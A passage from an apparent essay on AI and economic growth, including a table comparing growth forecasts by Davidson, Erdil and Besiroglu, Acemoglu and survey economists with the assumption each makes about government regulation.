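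Only a record of predictions about laws would show how well forecasters anticipate governments. The 2026 survey contains a few such predictions. Economists gave the Manhattan Project for AI a 15% chance of becoming policy by the end of 2026, and a universal basic income less than 1%. Even if both predictions prove accurate, they will be little evidence of whether legislators will let machines drive lorries or practise medicine.

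### The assumption behind each forecast

The forecasts below differ in place, period and definition, so their growth figures are not directly comparable. The survey figures are for the United States.

| Forecast | Growth figure | What it assumes governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main report | More than a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 | Some may refuse, but one willing country would be enough |
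| Davidson, appendix | About a 30% chance by 2100 | The same |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds by 2100 | They restrict some uses but are unlikely to prevent explosive growth |
| Besiroglu, in the debate | 65% chance of about 20% growth for a decade, if AI automates most tasks | They have strong reasons to give way, but the outcome is uncertain |
| Clancy, in the debate | 10–20% chance of the same | They update their rules slowly, which adds to many other obstacles |
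| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% growth by 2040 | They do not protect jobs that industrial expansion needs |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 percentage points a year of extra productivity growth | Little depends on them, because few tasks are worth automating soon |
| Economists in the survey, overall | 2.5% a year in 2025–29 and in 2045–49 | Each respondent's own unstated guess |
| Economists in the survey, rapid AI progress | 3.5% a year in 2045–49 | Each respondent's own unstated guess |
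| Economists and AI experts together, rapid AI progress | About 4% a year in 2045–49 | Each respondent's own unstated guess |
| AI experts in the survey, rapid AI progress | 5.3% a year in 2045–49 | Each respondent's own unstated guess |
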